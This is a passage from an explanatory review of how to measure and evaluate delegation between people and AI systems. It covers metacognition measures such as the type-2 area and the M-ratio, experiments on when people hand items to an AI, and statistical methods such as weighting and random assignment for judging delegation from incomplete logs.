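In the worked example, the person's answers alone allow a score of 67, and adding the AI's answers raises it by 13 points to 80. The person's answers add nothing to the AI's, because the AI is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree, assuming that "yes" and "no" answers are equally reliable. If the rational decision-maker also knows when the person feels sure, the score rises to 82. The person's contribution therefore depends on someone recording or using their confidence as well as their answer.

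Guo and colleagues tested the measure in an experiment with people recruited online. People improved more on their unaided decisions when the AI had more information to add to them. The researchers also designed an explanation that highlights which features of an item make the AI's prediction add information to people's own decisions. Showing it alongside a standard explanation of the prediction reduced errors more than showing the standard explanation alone. They recommend cross-validation, as with the earlier benchmark, and also check whether the estimated probabilities are calibrated.

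*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* splits the effect of AI differently, by comparing the team with the person alone. The AI's benefit is the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for using that information badly. If sureness is the only other information, the AI in the worked example could add 82 − 67 = 15 points. The person loses 6 of these through poor use and gains the other 9. If the penalty were larger than the added value, the person would do worse with the AI than alone.

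The paper studies one source of this penalty, which is that people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence when it draws on the same facts as their own judgment. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a test result raises it to 80%. The doctor and the AI both base their opinions on that test. A doctor who treats the two opinions as independent will become about 94% sure, when the evidence supports only 80%. In the paper's model, if the person and the AI share a moderate amount of information, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. If they share a lot, then as the AI gets stronger, the best arrangement switches directly from the person working alone to the AI working alone.

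The 2024 framework doesn't identify such causes. According to the framework, discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own, and a remedy for either kind of loss will probably affect the other. *Knowing (Not) to Know* provides some evidence that people's judgment of themselves matters. In two experiments, domain experts who received an explanation of how an AI generally makes its predictions became better at judging their own ability to do the task, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively.

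## Testing whether people know what they can do

Someone who delegates without seeing the AI's answer has to judge, item by item, whether they could do the work themselves. Fügener and colleagues call this ability metaknowledge and explain that it is valuable because delegating an item the person would get wrong can't lower the team's score, however bad the AI is. In the worked example, a person who kept exactly the 67 items they can do and delegated the other 33, of which the AI gets 25 right, would score 67 + 25 = 92. They would match the hindsight oracle's score without knowing anything about the AI.

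Nobody knows exactly what they can do, so researchers measure how accurately people judge their own abilities. They usually use signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells two things apart from their tendency to favor one answer.

### Type 1 and type 2

A type 1 question asks how well someone tells stimuli apart, for example loan applicants who will repay from those who won't. The theory assumes that each application leaves an impression of some strength, that good applicants leave a stronger impression on average, and that the person approves whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

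d' = z(share of good applicants approved) − z(share of bad applicants approved)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If the person in the worked example approves 67% of the good applicants and 33% of the bad ones, d' is 0.44 − (−0.44) = 0.88. Someone who approves 80% and 48% has almost the same d' (0.89) but leans towards approval. The criterion c measures this response bias. It is the negative of the average of the two z values, which is 0 for the first person and −0.40 for the second.

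Type 2 sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. It is high if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to report high or low confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so a well-calibrated person is right 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence.

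People can be good at one of these and bad at another. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person has perfect sensitivity but is hugely overconfident about their mistakes. If the person in the worked example reported 67% confidence on every item, they would be well calibrated overall but unable to say which items to delegate. Poor calibration mostly leads people to delegate too many or too few items, while poor sensitivity leads them to delegate the wrong ones.

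Some studies of AI advice collect confidence ratings but apply signal detection only to the answers. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and the guidance was wrong half the time. Participants rated their confidence in every judgment, but the study calculated d' and c only from their answers about whether the faces were real.

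Participants agreed with 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the wrong guidance, which Pearson and colleagues take as a sign that participants used it strategically. But a comparison group from an earlier study was 67% accurate without guidance, so its answers would have matched about 67% of the correct guidance and 33% of the wrong guidance. The guidance therefore seems to have raised agreement by about 9 percentage points when it was correct and 10 when it was wrong. A type 2 analysis could show whether people were at least less confident when they followed wrong guidance.

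### Confidence in the worked example

The person in the worked example felt sure about 53 of the 67 items they get right and 9 of the 33 they get wrong. A simple summary of type 2 sensitivity is the one-point area:

area = (1 + share of right answers marked sure − share of wrong answers marked sure) / 2

The area is (1 + 0.79 − 0.27) / 2 = 0.76. This is the chance that the person was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

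Keeping an item instead of delegating it suggests that the person thinks they can do it, so researchers can also use that choice as a measure of confidence when a study has no confidence ratings. They still need the person's own answers to the delegated items.

| Report of confidence | Of 67 right answers | Of 33 wrong answers | One-point area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt sure | 53 (79%) | 9 (27%) | 0.76 |
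| Kept the item | 45 (67%) | 15 (45%) | 0.61 |

The person's choices reflect less self-knowledge than their feelings do. They scored 76, but would have scored 82 if they had delegated every item they felt unsure about and kept every item they felt sure about. All 6 of those lost points come from the 25 items that only the AI gets right. The person felt unsure about 19 of these but delegated only 13. The remaining 10 points, between 82 and the oracle's 92, were out of reach even if the person had acted on their feelings, because those feelings did not always match which items they should delegate.

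A clear rule might recover the 6 points, but the 10 points would require better self-knowledge or other information about the items. Some of those 10 points may also be due to luck.

With only 100 items, both areas are imprecise. If we treat the items as independent, the 95% margins of error are about 0.09 for sureness and 0.10 for keeping. The area for keeping could therefore be as low as 0.51, barely better than chance.

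Speed and decisiveness can also be measured without asking people anything, but they can mislead when used in place of confidence ratings. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) examined 541,621 reviews of an AI's bookkeeping and gave high scores to reviewers who worked fast, seldom revised their decisions and behaved consistently. Other reviewers left 68.8% of the high scorers' corrections unchanged, compared with 98.7% of the low scorers'. The exact figures deserve caution, because the authors list an affiliation with an accounting software company and a correction can go unchanged because nobody checked it. Still, a fast reviewer may be expert or careless, and the logs can't show which without data on outcomes.

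### The type-2 curve, meta-d' and the M-ratio

A rating scale with more than two levels gives a curve instead of one point. The researcher first counts only the top rating as "sure" and plots the share of right answers with that rating against the share of wrong ones. They then add the next rating down and plot again, until every rating is included. A four-level scale gives three points between the corners of the plot, and the area under the line through them is the type-2 area. This area avoids the effect of people generally reporting higher or lower confidence. Correlating confidence with accuracy is easier, but *The future of metacognition research* warns that such correlations also change with this general tendency.

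The type-2 area still depends on how good people are at the task. If someone makes perfect use of their evidence when rating their confidence, and signal detection theory describes them exactly, their area will be about 0.64 when they get 67% of two-choice items right and about 0.76 when they get 80% right. Someone with an area of 0.76 may therefore know no more about their own mistakes than we would expect from their skill.

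Meta-d' corrects for this by expressing type 2 sensitivity in the units of d'. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. To estimate it, the researcher first calculates d' and the response bias from the person's answers. For each candidate value of meta-d', the model then predicts how often each confidence level should accompany right and wrong answers. The researcher chooses the meta-d' and confidence thresholds that make the observed ratings most likely. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* fitted each participant in this way. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* instead used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which makes individual estimates less noisy by estimating the group and its members together.

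The M-ratio divides the result by the person's actual sensitivity:

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

A ratio of 1 means that people's confidence reflects all the evidence behind their answers. If d' is 0.88 and meta-d' is 0.70, the ratio is 0.8, so their confidence doesn't reflect some of that evidence. A ratio above 1 can arise if people learn more between answering and rating their confidence.

The model assumes two possible answers, normally distributed evidence and, in its usual form, equal spread for both kinds of stimulus. Real work may not meet these assumptions. Assuming no response bias, the person in the worked example would have a meta-d' of about 2.4 and an M-ratio of about 2.7. An M-ratio this high is a reason to be wary of the invented data. The person is right on only 14 of the 38 unsure items, so on yes-or-no questions they would do better to reverse every unsure answer. An ideal observer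 would already have done so. Misleading items could produce a similar pattern in real data, in which case a high M-ratio would be poor evidence of unusual self-knowledge.

Servajean and Servajean applied meta-d' to three language models from 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508). Each model judged short texts in three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials per task, and rated its confidence. Every M-ratio fell between 0.5 and 1, so the ratings contained useful information but less than they could have. One task was to detect whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5's d' on this task was more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in M-ratio were too uncertain to matter in practice, so GPT-5 was not clearly better at using its evidence to judge its own answers.

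### How dependable the measures are

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) is the most thorough comparison, testing 17 measures on six large datasets of two-choice tasks. To check whether each measure responds to self-knowledge, Rahnev lowered the confidence ratings of a few right answers by one point and raised those of a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should.

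The measures fell more clearly when there were more trials. When Rahnev altered 2% of the ratings, the average measure dropped by 0.35 standard deviations with 50 trials and by 1.04 with 400. With 50 trials, the ordinary fluctuation in a person's score is therefore almost three times as large as the drop. Most of the measures were about equally precise.

Many measures depended strongly on task performance but only weakly on response bias or a tendency to report high confidence. Scores from two halves of the same data agreed very well, but most measures had poor test-retest reliability. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found quite poor test-retest reliability for the M-ratio at standard trial numbers. It found that the M-ratio depends only weakly on task performance, while the difference meta-d' − d' depends on it heavily.

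An employer should therefore not use one short test to rank staff by self-knowledge. As with RAIR and RSR, comparing groups is safer.

The M-ratio suits psychologists who want to know how well people use their evidence. For delegation, the uncorrected type-2 area is often more useful, because a team benefits when people can pick out their own mistakes, whether that ability comes from insight or from skill at the task. The area also works with more than two possible answers, as in the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues.

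### Teaching people when to delegate

In Study 1, described earlier, people could delegate images to a more accurate AI but gained little from it. Study 2 tested three possible reasons: people didn't know which images they could classify, didn't have a good rule for delegating, or didn't want to delegate.

The 453 participants again classified 100 images and could get help from an AI that was 77% accurate. This time they rated their certainty about every image from 1 to 4. Participants in one group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised those in a second group to delegate whenever their certainty was 3 or lower. In a third group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

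| Group | People | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who were only told the rule delegated as much as people who had to follow it, so unwillingness to use the AI was not the main problem. Delegation rose by 20 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 2 or 3. The accuracy gain was statistically significant only when the rule was enforced, and then only barely (p = 0.048). Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

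The extra hand-overs were still better than random ones. Sending another 20% of images to the AI at random would have raised accuracy by about 1 point, because people working alone in Study 1 were about 5 points less accurate than the AI. The actual gain was larger, which suggests that people's certainty helped predict whether they were right. In the free-choice group, people who kept an image were right 43% of the time when their certainty was 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4.

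Fügener and colleagues then compared people's certainty about each image with its difficulty, measured by the share of people in Study 1 who had classified it correctly. On the 59 images that at least 70% had got right, certainty followed difficulty closely. The fitted average rose from about 2.9 for an image that 70% got right to 3.9 for one that everyone did. On the 41 harder images, the fitted average rose only from about 2.7 for an image that 10% got right to 2.9 for one that 60% did.

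People delegated the images that felt difficult, with or without the rule, so for the hard images, delegation was almost unrelated to actual difficulty. The researchers conclude that people followed a sensible strategy but lacked the metaknowledge to make it work.

Study 3 tested whether feedback would help. After every image, 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one, while a similar number got no feedback. The feedback group delegated 12.4% of images and was 54.4% accurate, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for the group without feedback. On the hard images, people's certainty still didn't vary with difficulty.

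This was a weak test, however. Like Study 4, it took place during the pandemic, and participants were about 20 points less accurate than those in Study 2. Half of each group delegated at most 1% of the images, although delegating everything would have raised their accuracy to 77%. People who pay little attention to the task probably pay little attention to feedback.

### What image averages can hide

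The conclusion about metaknowledge rests largely on averages for each image, and there are two reasons to question it.

Splitting the images into easy and hard sets doesn't explain the result here, even though it narrows the range of difficulty in each set, which weakens correlations. The reported regressions imply that difficulty varied about twice as much among the hard images as among the easy ones (standard deviations of roughly 14 and 7 percentage points). The slope for the hard images is also clearly lower than for the easy ones, even allowing for its margin of error. The split does hide one kind of knowledge, since people were less certain about hard images than easy ones overall. All the studies used the same 100 images, so finding the pattern repeatedly doesn't show that it would appear with other images.

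The larger problem is that an image's difficulty for other people is not the same as one's own chance of being right about it. For example, on one hard image, 60% of people might be right, with an average certainty of 3.2, compared with 2.2 for those who are wrong. On another, which looks misleadingly like something else, 20% might be right, with an average certainty of 3.6, compared with 2.6 for those who are wrong. Average certainty would be 2.8 for both images, so it wouldn't follow difficulty, even though on each image those who are right are one point more certain than those who are wrong.

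Accuracy rose from 43% to 87% across the four certainty levels, which shows that people had some self-knowledge. But these figures combine easy and hard images, and some of the rise must come from people being surer about easy ones. A direct test would calculate a type-2 area for each person using only the hard images. The group with the enforced rule may already have provided the data, since the computer seems to have replaced their answers only after they had given them. However, that group's certainty ratings are flawed, because participants could avoid delegation by claiming to be certain, and Fügener and colleagues suspect that some did.

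The experiments show that people could not rank hard images by how difficult others found them, but people may have been better at recognizing their own mistakes.

### Overestimating one's own ability

Misjudging overall ability can affect reliance even if a person knows which items are harder for them. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions with an AI's advice. People who overestimated their performance relied on the AI less, and under-relied on it as a result.

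The comparison is partly between weaker and stronger reasoners, because low scorers have more room to overestimate themselves. Their under-reliance therefore does more harm, but it is also harder to tell how much of it overconfidence caused.

He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-assessments with a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Participants' self-assessments became much more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI slightly more appropriately, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated themselves relied on it significantly less appropriately than before.

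People who underestimate their own ability use the AI more, which helps if the AI is good. When the tutorial shows them that they are better than they thought, they may conclude that they are also better than the AI. Correcting their view of themselves can therefore make them rely on the AI too little, if they had underestimated it as well. Explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't improve self-assessment or reliance.

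### Finding the point of indifference

Research on reminders offers a way to measure over-use without asking people how confident they are. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, had people drag numbered circles off a screen in order and remember that a few had to go to a particular side. People could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each circle they remembered, or set reminders and earn between 2 and 9 points for each.

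The method compares the number of points at which a person should be indifferent between memory and reminders with the number at which they actually are. To find the first, the researchers require the person to use memory on some trials and reminders on others, and measure their accuracy with each. If someone is 60% accurate from memory and 100% accurate with reminders, and a correct answer from memory earns 10 points, the two options are equally good when a correct answer with a reminder earns 6. The researchers find the second number from the trials where the person chooses. If they still choose reminders at 5 points and switch to memory only below 4, they are using reminders too much.

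The same calculation would work for delegation. Suppose that, in the worked example, a right answer earns 10 points if the person gives it and fewer if the AI does. The two options are worth the same on average when the AI's right answers earn 10 × 67/80 = 8.4 points, so someone who is indifferent at 6 points over-uses the AI. A researcher can also calculate this separately for the items the person is unsure and sure about. The figure is 10 × 14/29 = 4.8 points for the unsure items and 10 × 53/51 = 10.4 for the sure ones, so the person should not delegate the sure items even if the AI's right answers also earn 10 points. A person who has the same indifference point for both kinds of item is not using their confidence to decide when to delegate.

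Studies of reminders also show why it is risky to treat every unnecessary hand-over as a failure of self-knowledge. Low confidence leads people to set more reminders, and in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* it did so regardless of how well they actually remembered, much as felt difficulty guided delegation in Study 2. But *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes a group that was overconfident about its memory and still used reminders too often, possibly to avoid the effort of remembering.

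That may be why training has had mixed results. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, training made people's judgments of their memory more accurate but didn't change their overuse of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert tried again with a bonus for the top-scoring half of participants, to give people a reason to choose well. On five practice trials, participants predicted how much they would remember and then learned how much they had actually remembered. Among 164 people, the training improved both their self-assessments and their use of reminders. A second experiment with 416 people repeated the result and found that predictions without feedback did not help.

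This is more encouraging than Study 3 on images, but Ngai and Gilbert's participants only had to learn how good their memory was in general. People who delegate images also have to learn which images they get wrong, and an indifference point for a whole task can't show whether they have learned that.

### Why delegation also needs a view of the AI

To delegate well, people have to compare their own chance of getting each item right with the AI's, as learning-to-defer systems do. They could ignore the AI's abilities only if they knew for certain which items they would get right.

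The rule in Study 2 told people to delegate at certainty 3 because their expected accuracy there was below the AI's overall 77%. But images that people find hard may be hard for the AI too, and ignoring this may have weakened the rule. If people in the enforced group were right on 87% of the images they kept, as the free-choice group was at certainty 4, the AI was right on only about 59% of those it received. People in the free-choice group were right on 68% of the images they kept at certainty 3, so the rule may have sent the AI some images that people would have judged more accurately. This is only a rough estimate, because if people did inflate their ratings, their accuracy at certainty 4 was probably lower and the AI's accuracy on the rest higher.

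In the worked example, someone who delegates well because they know about the AI can look ignorant of their own ability. Suppose they follow the rule that scored 86 earlier and keep only the 22 self-employed applicants they feel sure about. They keep 21 of the 67 items they would get right and 1 of the 33 they would get wrong. If we treat keeping an item as a report of confidence, the type-2 area falls from 0.76 to 0.64. A low area calculated from what people keep is therefore evidence of poor self-knowledge only if they had no good reason to delegate items they could do.

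In the advice setting, an AI can help people compare its chance of being right with their own by stating its confidence in each answer. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a formula for the accuracy people would reach if they followed the AI exactly when its chance was higher. Suppose a person has a 67% chance of being right on every item. An AI that is 80% accurate but whose confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones (an area of 0.60) would raise the person's accuracy to about 80%. An AI that is only 75% accurate but has an area of 0.85 would raise it to about 82%. In their experiment with 110 people, advice from AIs with better type 2 sensitivity led to better decisions. The formula assumes that people are perfectly calibrated, so it gives an upper limit for most real teams.

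People may have all this information and still combine it badly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way dots were moving on a screen, first alone and then with advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed from the participant in accuracy, average confidence or how well their confidence matched their accuracy from trial to trial. They used a Bayesian model to calculate the best final answer from everything the person could know at that point.

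In the first experiment, participants learned about the advisers from feedback, and advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. They recognized which adviser was better than they were, but with that adviser they finished 12 points below the model. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, which would justify giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but participants gave it 0.36 on average. They used their own confidence fairly well but made far too little use of the adviser's. They were also swayed by advisers who were more confident in general, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

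In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own and the adviser's accuracy, average confidence and type 2 sensitivity before each block of trials. Participants still made the same errors. Information that helps people delegate, such as the AI's certainty in Taudien and colleagues' experiment, may therefore work better if the tool also compares the person with the AI and recommends who should take the item.

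## Evaluating delegation when only one party's outcome is seen

Most of the scores described so far require knowing how the person and the AI would each do on the same items. In live work, only the AI's result is seen on a delegated item, and only the person's on a kept item. A manager with only the log of the 100 items in the worked example would see that the AI got 31 of the 40 delegated items right and the person got 45 of the 60 kept items right. The manager couldn't see that the person would have got 22 of the delegated items right, or that the AI would have got 49 of the kept items right.

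The log is incomplete and also misleading, because it makes the person and the AI look about equally accurate. The AI is right on 77.5% of the items delegated to it, and the person is right on 75% of the items they kept. Over all 100 items, the AI would be right on 80 and the person on 67. The person looks better than they are because they delegated many of the items they would have got wrong.

### What the log leaves open

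If the person had delegated everything, the score would have been the AI's 31 right answers in the log plus anywhere from 0 to 60 more on the kept items, for a total between 31% and 91%. By the same reasoning, the person working alone could have scored between 45% and 85%. The team scored 76%, so the effect of delegating could be anything from a loss of 9 right answers to a gain of 31. The actual effect was a gain of 9. Allocation accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

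A log of 100,000 items in the same proportions would let the manager estimate its two rates very precisely, but the ranges would be just as wide. To narrow them, the manager needs either new results for the party whose outcomes weren't seen or an assumption about what those results would be.

### Running the AI unseen on kept items

As in a laboratory study, the manager can run the AI unseen on the items the person kept. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* shows that this reveals the effect of human handling on every item a person handled:

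effect of keeping an item = (1 if the person is right) − (1 if the AI is right)

In the worked example, the effect is −1 on the 12 kept items that only the AI gets right, +1 on the 8 that only the person gets right, and 0 on the other 40. Keeping these 60 items lost the person a net four right answers, or 6.7 per 100 kept items. The manager now knows that delegating everything would score exactly 80. The person's score alone is still between 45 and 85, and the hindsight oracle's is between 88 and 97.

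The test has to use the version of the AI that was in service at the time, with the information it would have had. The test may be impossible if each run is expensive or has side effects, or if the AI's owner won't share its predictions with an outside auditor.

If running the AI or checking its answers is costly, the manager can audit a random sample of the kept items. With 12 of the 60, the 95% margin of error on the AI's accuracy is

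1.96 × √(0.817 × 0.183 / 12) = 0.22, or 22 points

If the AI gets 10 of the 12 right, the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 95%. Quadrupling the size of the audit halves the margin. The last column of the table assumes a log long enough that the AI's accuracy on delegated items is known precisely.

| Kept items audited | Margin on the AI's accuracy on kept items | Margin on the score if everything were delegated |
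|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 48 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 192 | 5.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 768 | 2.7 points | 1.6 points |

These margins apply when the audited items are a sample from a continuing stream of work. If the manager cared only about these 60 items, the margin with 12 audited items would be about 20 points, and running the AI on all 60 would eliminate it.

An audit large enough to estimate the AI's accuracy may still be too small to show whether the person should have kept the items. In the worked example, the person's and the AI's accuracy on kept items differ by only 6.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the manager would need to audit about 580 items, even when comparing the two results on each item.

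The person's missing answers are harder to obtain than the AI's. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that an AI can be run again on past cases, but nobody can observe what an officer who decided a case with AI assistance would have decided without it. The nearest substitute is to have the person do a delegated item unaided. Doing this for 12 of the 40 delegated items takes back 30% of the working time that delegation saved. The audit also has to be larger, because accuracy near 50% takes more answers to estimate with the same margin than accuracy near 80%. The person would get 55% of the delegated items right, so an 11-point margin requires about 79 of their answers, compared with 48 from the AI.

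If only an expert can tell whether an AI's answers are good, even evaluating the AI requires some human work. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that logs of how often an AI's answers pass verification may not show how often they meet an expert's standards. The paper proves a lower limit on the number of expert evaluations that a safe delegation procedure needs. The limit holds even if the procedure can run the AI without restriction and choose which tasks to have evaluated as it goes.

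### When the correct answer is missing too

Running the AI unseen works only if someone knows the correct answer. In lending, whether anyone learns it often depends on the decision itself. D'Amour describes advising a microlending company on whether an AI could improve on its loan officers. The repayment record showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there was no record when an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because the loan was never made.

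Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail, where a court learns whether released defendants return but not whether jailed defendants would have. The released defendants are not a random sample, since judges choose them partly because they seem likely to return.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that when outcomes are recorded only for people who were approved, standard tests measure a model's error only among those people. Suppose a bank approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and a model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of them. Its accuracy over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 400 it would predict correctly. Training on the same data causes a related problem. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert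 consistency* (2018), the model learns to predict outcomes for people an expert has already selected, rather than for all applicants.

A manager who audits kept loans therefore can't score some of the disagreements. If the person approved the loan and the AI would have refused it, the outcome shows which of them was right. If the person refused it, the manager knows the AI's answer but not whether it was right.

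### Assigning some items at random

Random assignment can supply both parties' missing results. The person first records whether they would keep or delegate each item, and a computer then overrides that choice on a few randomly chosen items. Suppose the computer assigns 200 items like those in the worked example this way, sending 100 to each party. The AI should get about 80 right and the person about 67, a difference of 13 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12 points.

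The recorded choices provide two numbers that the manager's log could not. Of the 100 items sent to the AI, the person would have kept about 60, and the AI gets about 49 of those right. Of the 100 sent to the person, they would have delegated about 40, and they get about 22 of those right.

Random assignment produces about 2.5 fewer right answers per 100 items than letting the person choose (73.5 on average, compared with 76). An organization can limit this loss by randomizing only a small share of its work, and should leave out any item that one party can't safely handle. Companies sometimes accept the loss. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment in which an algorithm overrode human résumé screeners at random, and the candidates it selected did better.

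When a person must make every decision, researchers can randomize whether that person sees the AI's advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) proved that such a trial lets researchers measure exactly how much the advice changes the error rate, even though selective labels prevent them from measuring the error rate itself.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Officer without advice | Officer with advice |
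|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 650 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 62 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 588 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But because applicants were assigned at random, the number who would repay if approved, G, should be the same in both groups. Officers wrongly refused G − 540 applicants without advice and G − 588 with it, so advice prevented 48 wrong refusals whatever G is. It also led to 2 more wrong approvals, so officers with advice made 46 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants.

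D'Amour shows that the same result can be written in terms of two figures that lenders already track. If a wrong refusal costs w times as much as a wrong approval:

change in cost = (1 + w) × change in defaults − w × change in approvals

With w = 1 this is 2 × 2 − 50 = −46, as before. If a wrong approval costs ten times as much as a wrong refusal, w is 0.1 and the change is −2.8, so the advice saves the equivalent of 2.8 defaults. The calculation assumes that advice affects repayment only through the officer's decision. This assumption would fail if borrowers behaved differently on hearing that an AI had assessed them, or if approving one applicant changed whether another repaid.

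Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system, recommended cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of hearings. In the interim data, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of 943 hearings without it and 75.5% of 948 hearings with it. The recommendations had some influence but did not significantly change how often the judge misclassified people.

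### Weighting and predicting from the log

If nobody can collect new results, the manager has to adjust the log for the way the person chose. Inverse-propensity weighting does this by giving more weight to results from kinds of item that the person rarely delegates. The propensity e(x) is the chance that the person delegates an item with recorded features x. The estimate for delegating everything is

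AI's accuracy = (1/N) × sum over delegated items of (1 if the AI is right, otherwise 0) / e(x)

Suppose the log records whether the person felt sure about each item. The following breakdown is consistent with the original table.

| | Unsure | Sure |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 38 | 62 |
| Delegated | 25 | 15 |
| AI right on delegated items | 19 | 12 |
| Kept | 13 | 47 |
| Person right on kept items | 5 | 40 |

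The person delegated 15 of the 62 sure items, so each of those stands for 62/15 = 4.1 items. Each delegated unsure item stands for 38/25 = 1.5. The estimates, using the share of items kept as the weight for the person, are:

AI: 19 × 38/25 + 12 × 62/15 = 78.5

person: 5 × 38/13 + 40 × 62/47 = 67.4

The true scores are 80 and 67, but the two parties' raw figures in the log are almost equal. Weighting recovers most of the 13-point gap without any new data, though the margins of error are still about 14 points for the AI and 12 for the person.

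Weighting requires ignorability, which means that among items with the same recorded features, the ones the person delegates are no easier or harder for either party than the ones they keep. It also requires overlap, meaning the person sometimes delegates and sometimes keeps every kind of item. If they never delegate loans above a certain size, e(x) is zero for those loans and the log has no record of how the AI would handle them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that overlap is often an unreasonable assumption when experts decide which outcomes anyone sees, because they may almost never select some cases.

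People who decide inconsistently leave more useful records. In Cowgill's model, an algorithm can remove human biases from its training data only if the human decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise it reproduces the biases or makes them worse.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, used weighting to train a system that divides work between people and an algorithm. "Bandit feedback" means seeing the result only of the action taken. They started from a log in which people had made every decision. Suppose doctors give a drug to 20% of patients with a certain profile, and an algorithm would give it to all of them. The method estimates the algorithm's results from the patients who received the drug, counting each one five times. A second model then learns which cases to route to the algorithm and which to a person, allowing for the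 cost of the person's time.

Gao and colleagues tested the approach on five datasets in which each item has known correct labels, so they could tell what would have happened under every choice. They simulated a log that revealed whether one chosen label was correct and hid the rest. With both simulated and real human answers, the combined system earned more than either the people or the algorithm alone. Matching cases to particular people improved it further. The combined system's advantage over the algorithm alone tended to shrink when they used a more powerful model, so today's systems may not show the same gains. A follow-up, *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023), develops the approach for personalized decisions such as choosing a treatment.

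An alternative to weighting is to predict the missing results from similar items. Doubly robust estimation combines the two. For the person working alone, let m(x) be their predicted accuracy on an item and k(x) the chance that they keep it:

person's accuracy = average over all items of [m(x) + kept × (right − m(x)) / k(x)]

Here "kept" and "right" are 1 if true and 0 if not. The formula starts with the prediction for every item and corrects it using the errors observed on kept items. Suppose the manager guesses that the person is right on 50% of unsure items and 80% of sure ones. The predictions alone give an estimate of 68.6. Among the items they kept, the person did worse than predicted on the unsure ones (5 right instead of 6.5) and better on the sure ones (40 instead of 37.6). The corrections are therefore −4.4 and +3.2, and the estimate is again 67.4.

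The method is called doubly robust because it needs only the weights or the predictions to be right, not both. If the manager wrongly assumes that the person keeps 60% of both kinds of item, but predicts the person's accuracy from the observed rates for sure and unsure items, the estimate is still 67.4. If both the weights and the predictions are wrong, it is 70.1. Neither can make up for a feature that is missing from the log. D'Amour describes the conditions for Ben-Michael and colleagues' estimates as particularly mild in a randomized trial, partly because the researcher knows the assignment probabilities.

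### Comparing people who delegate at different rates

Some organizations already assign work to people more or less at random. If those people delegate at different rates, comparing them can show what the extra delegation achieves. Suppose one reviewer delegates 40% of items and finishes with a score of 76%, while another delegates 60% and scores 79%. Then:

gain per extra hand-over = (79 − 76) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 15 points

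So the AI is about 15 points more accurate than a person on the items that only the second reviewer would delegate. This is an instrumental-variable estimate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives conditions under which the same idea can identify a model's error rate under selective labels. Reviewers must differ systematically in how they decide, and which reviewer gets an item must be unrelated to the item's hidden features. The calculation above also assumes that the second reviewer would delegate everything the first one would.

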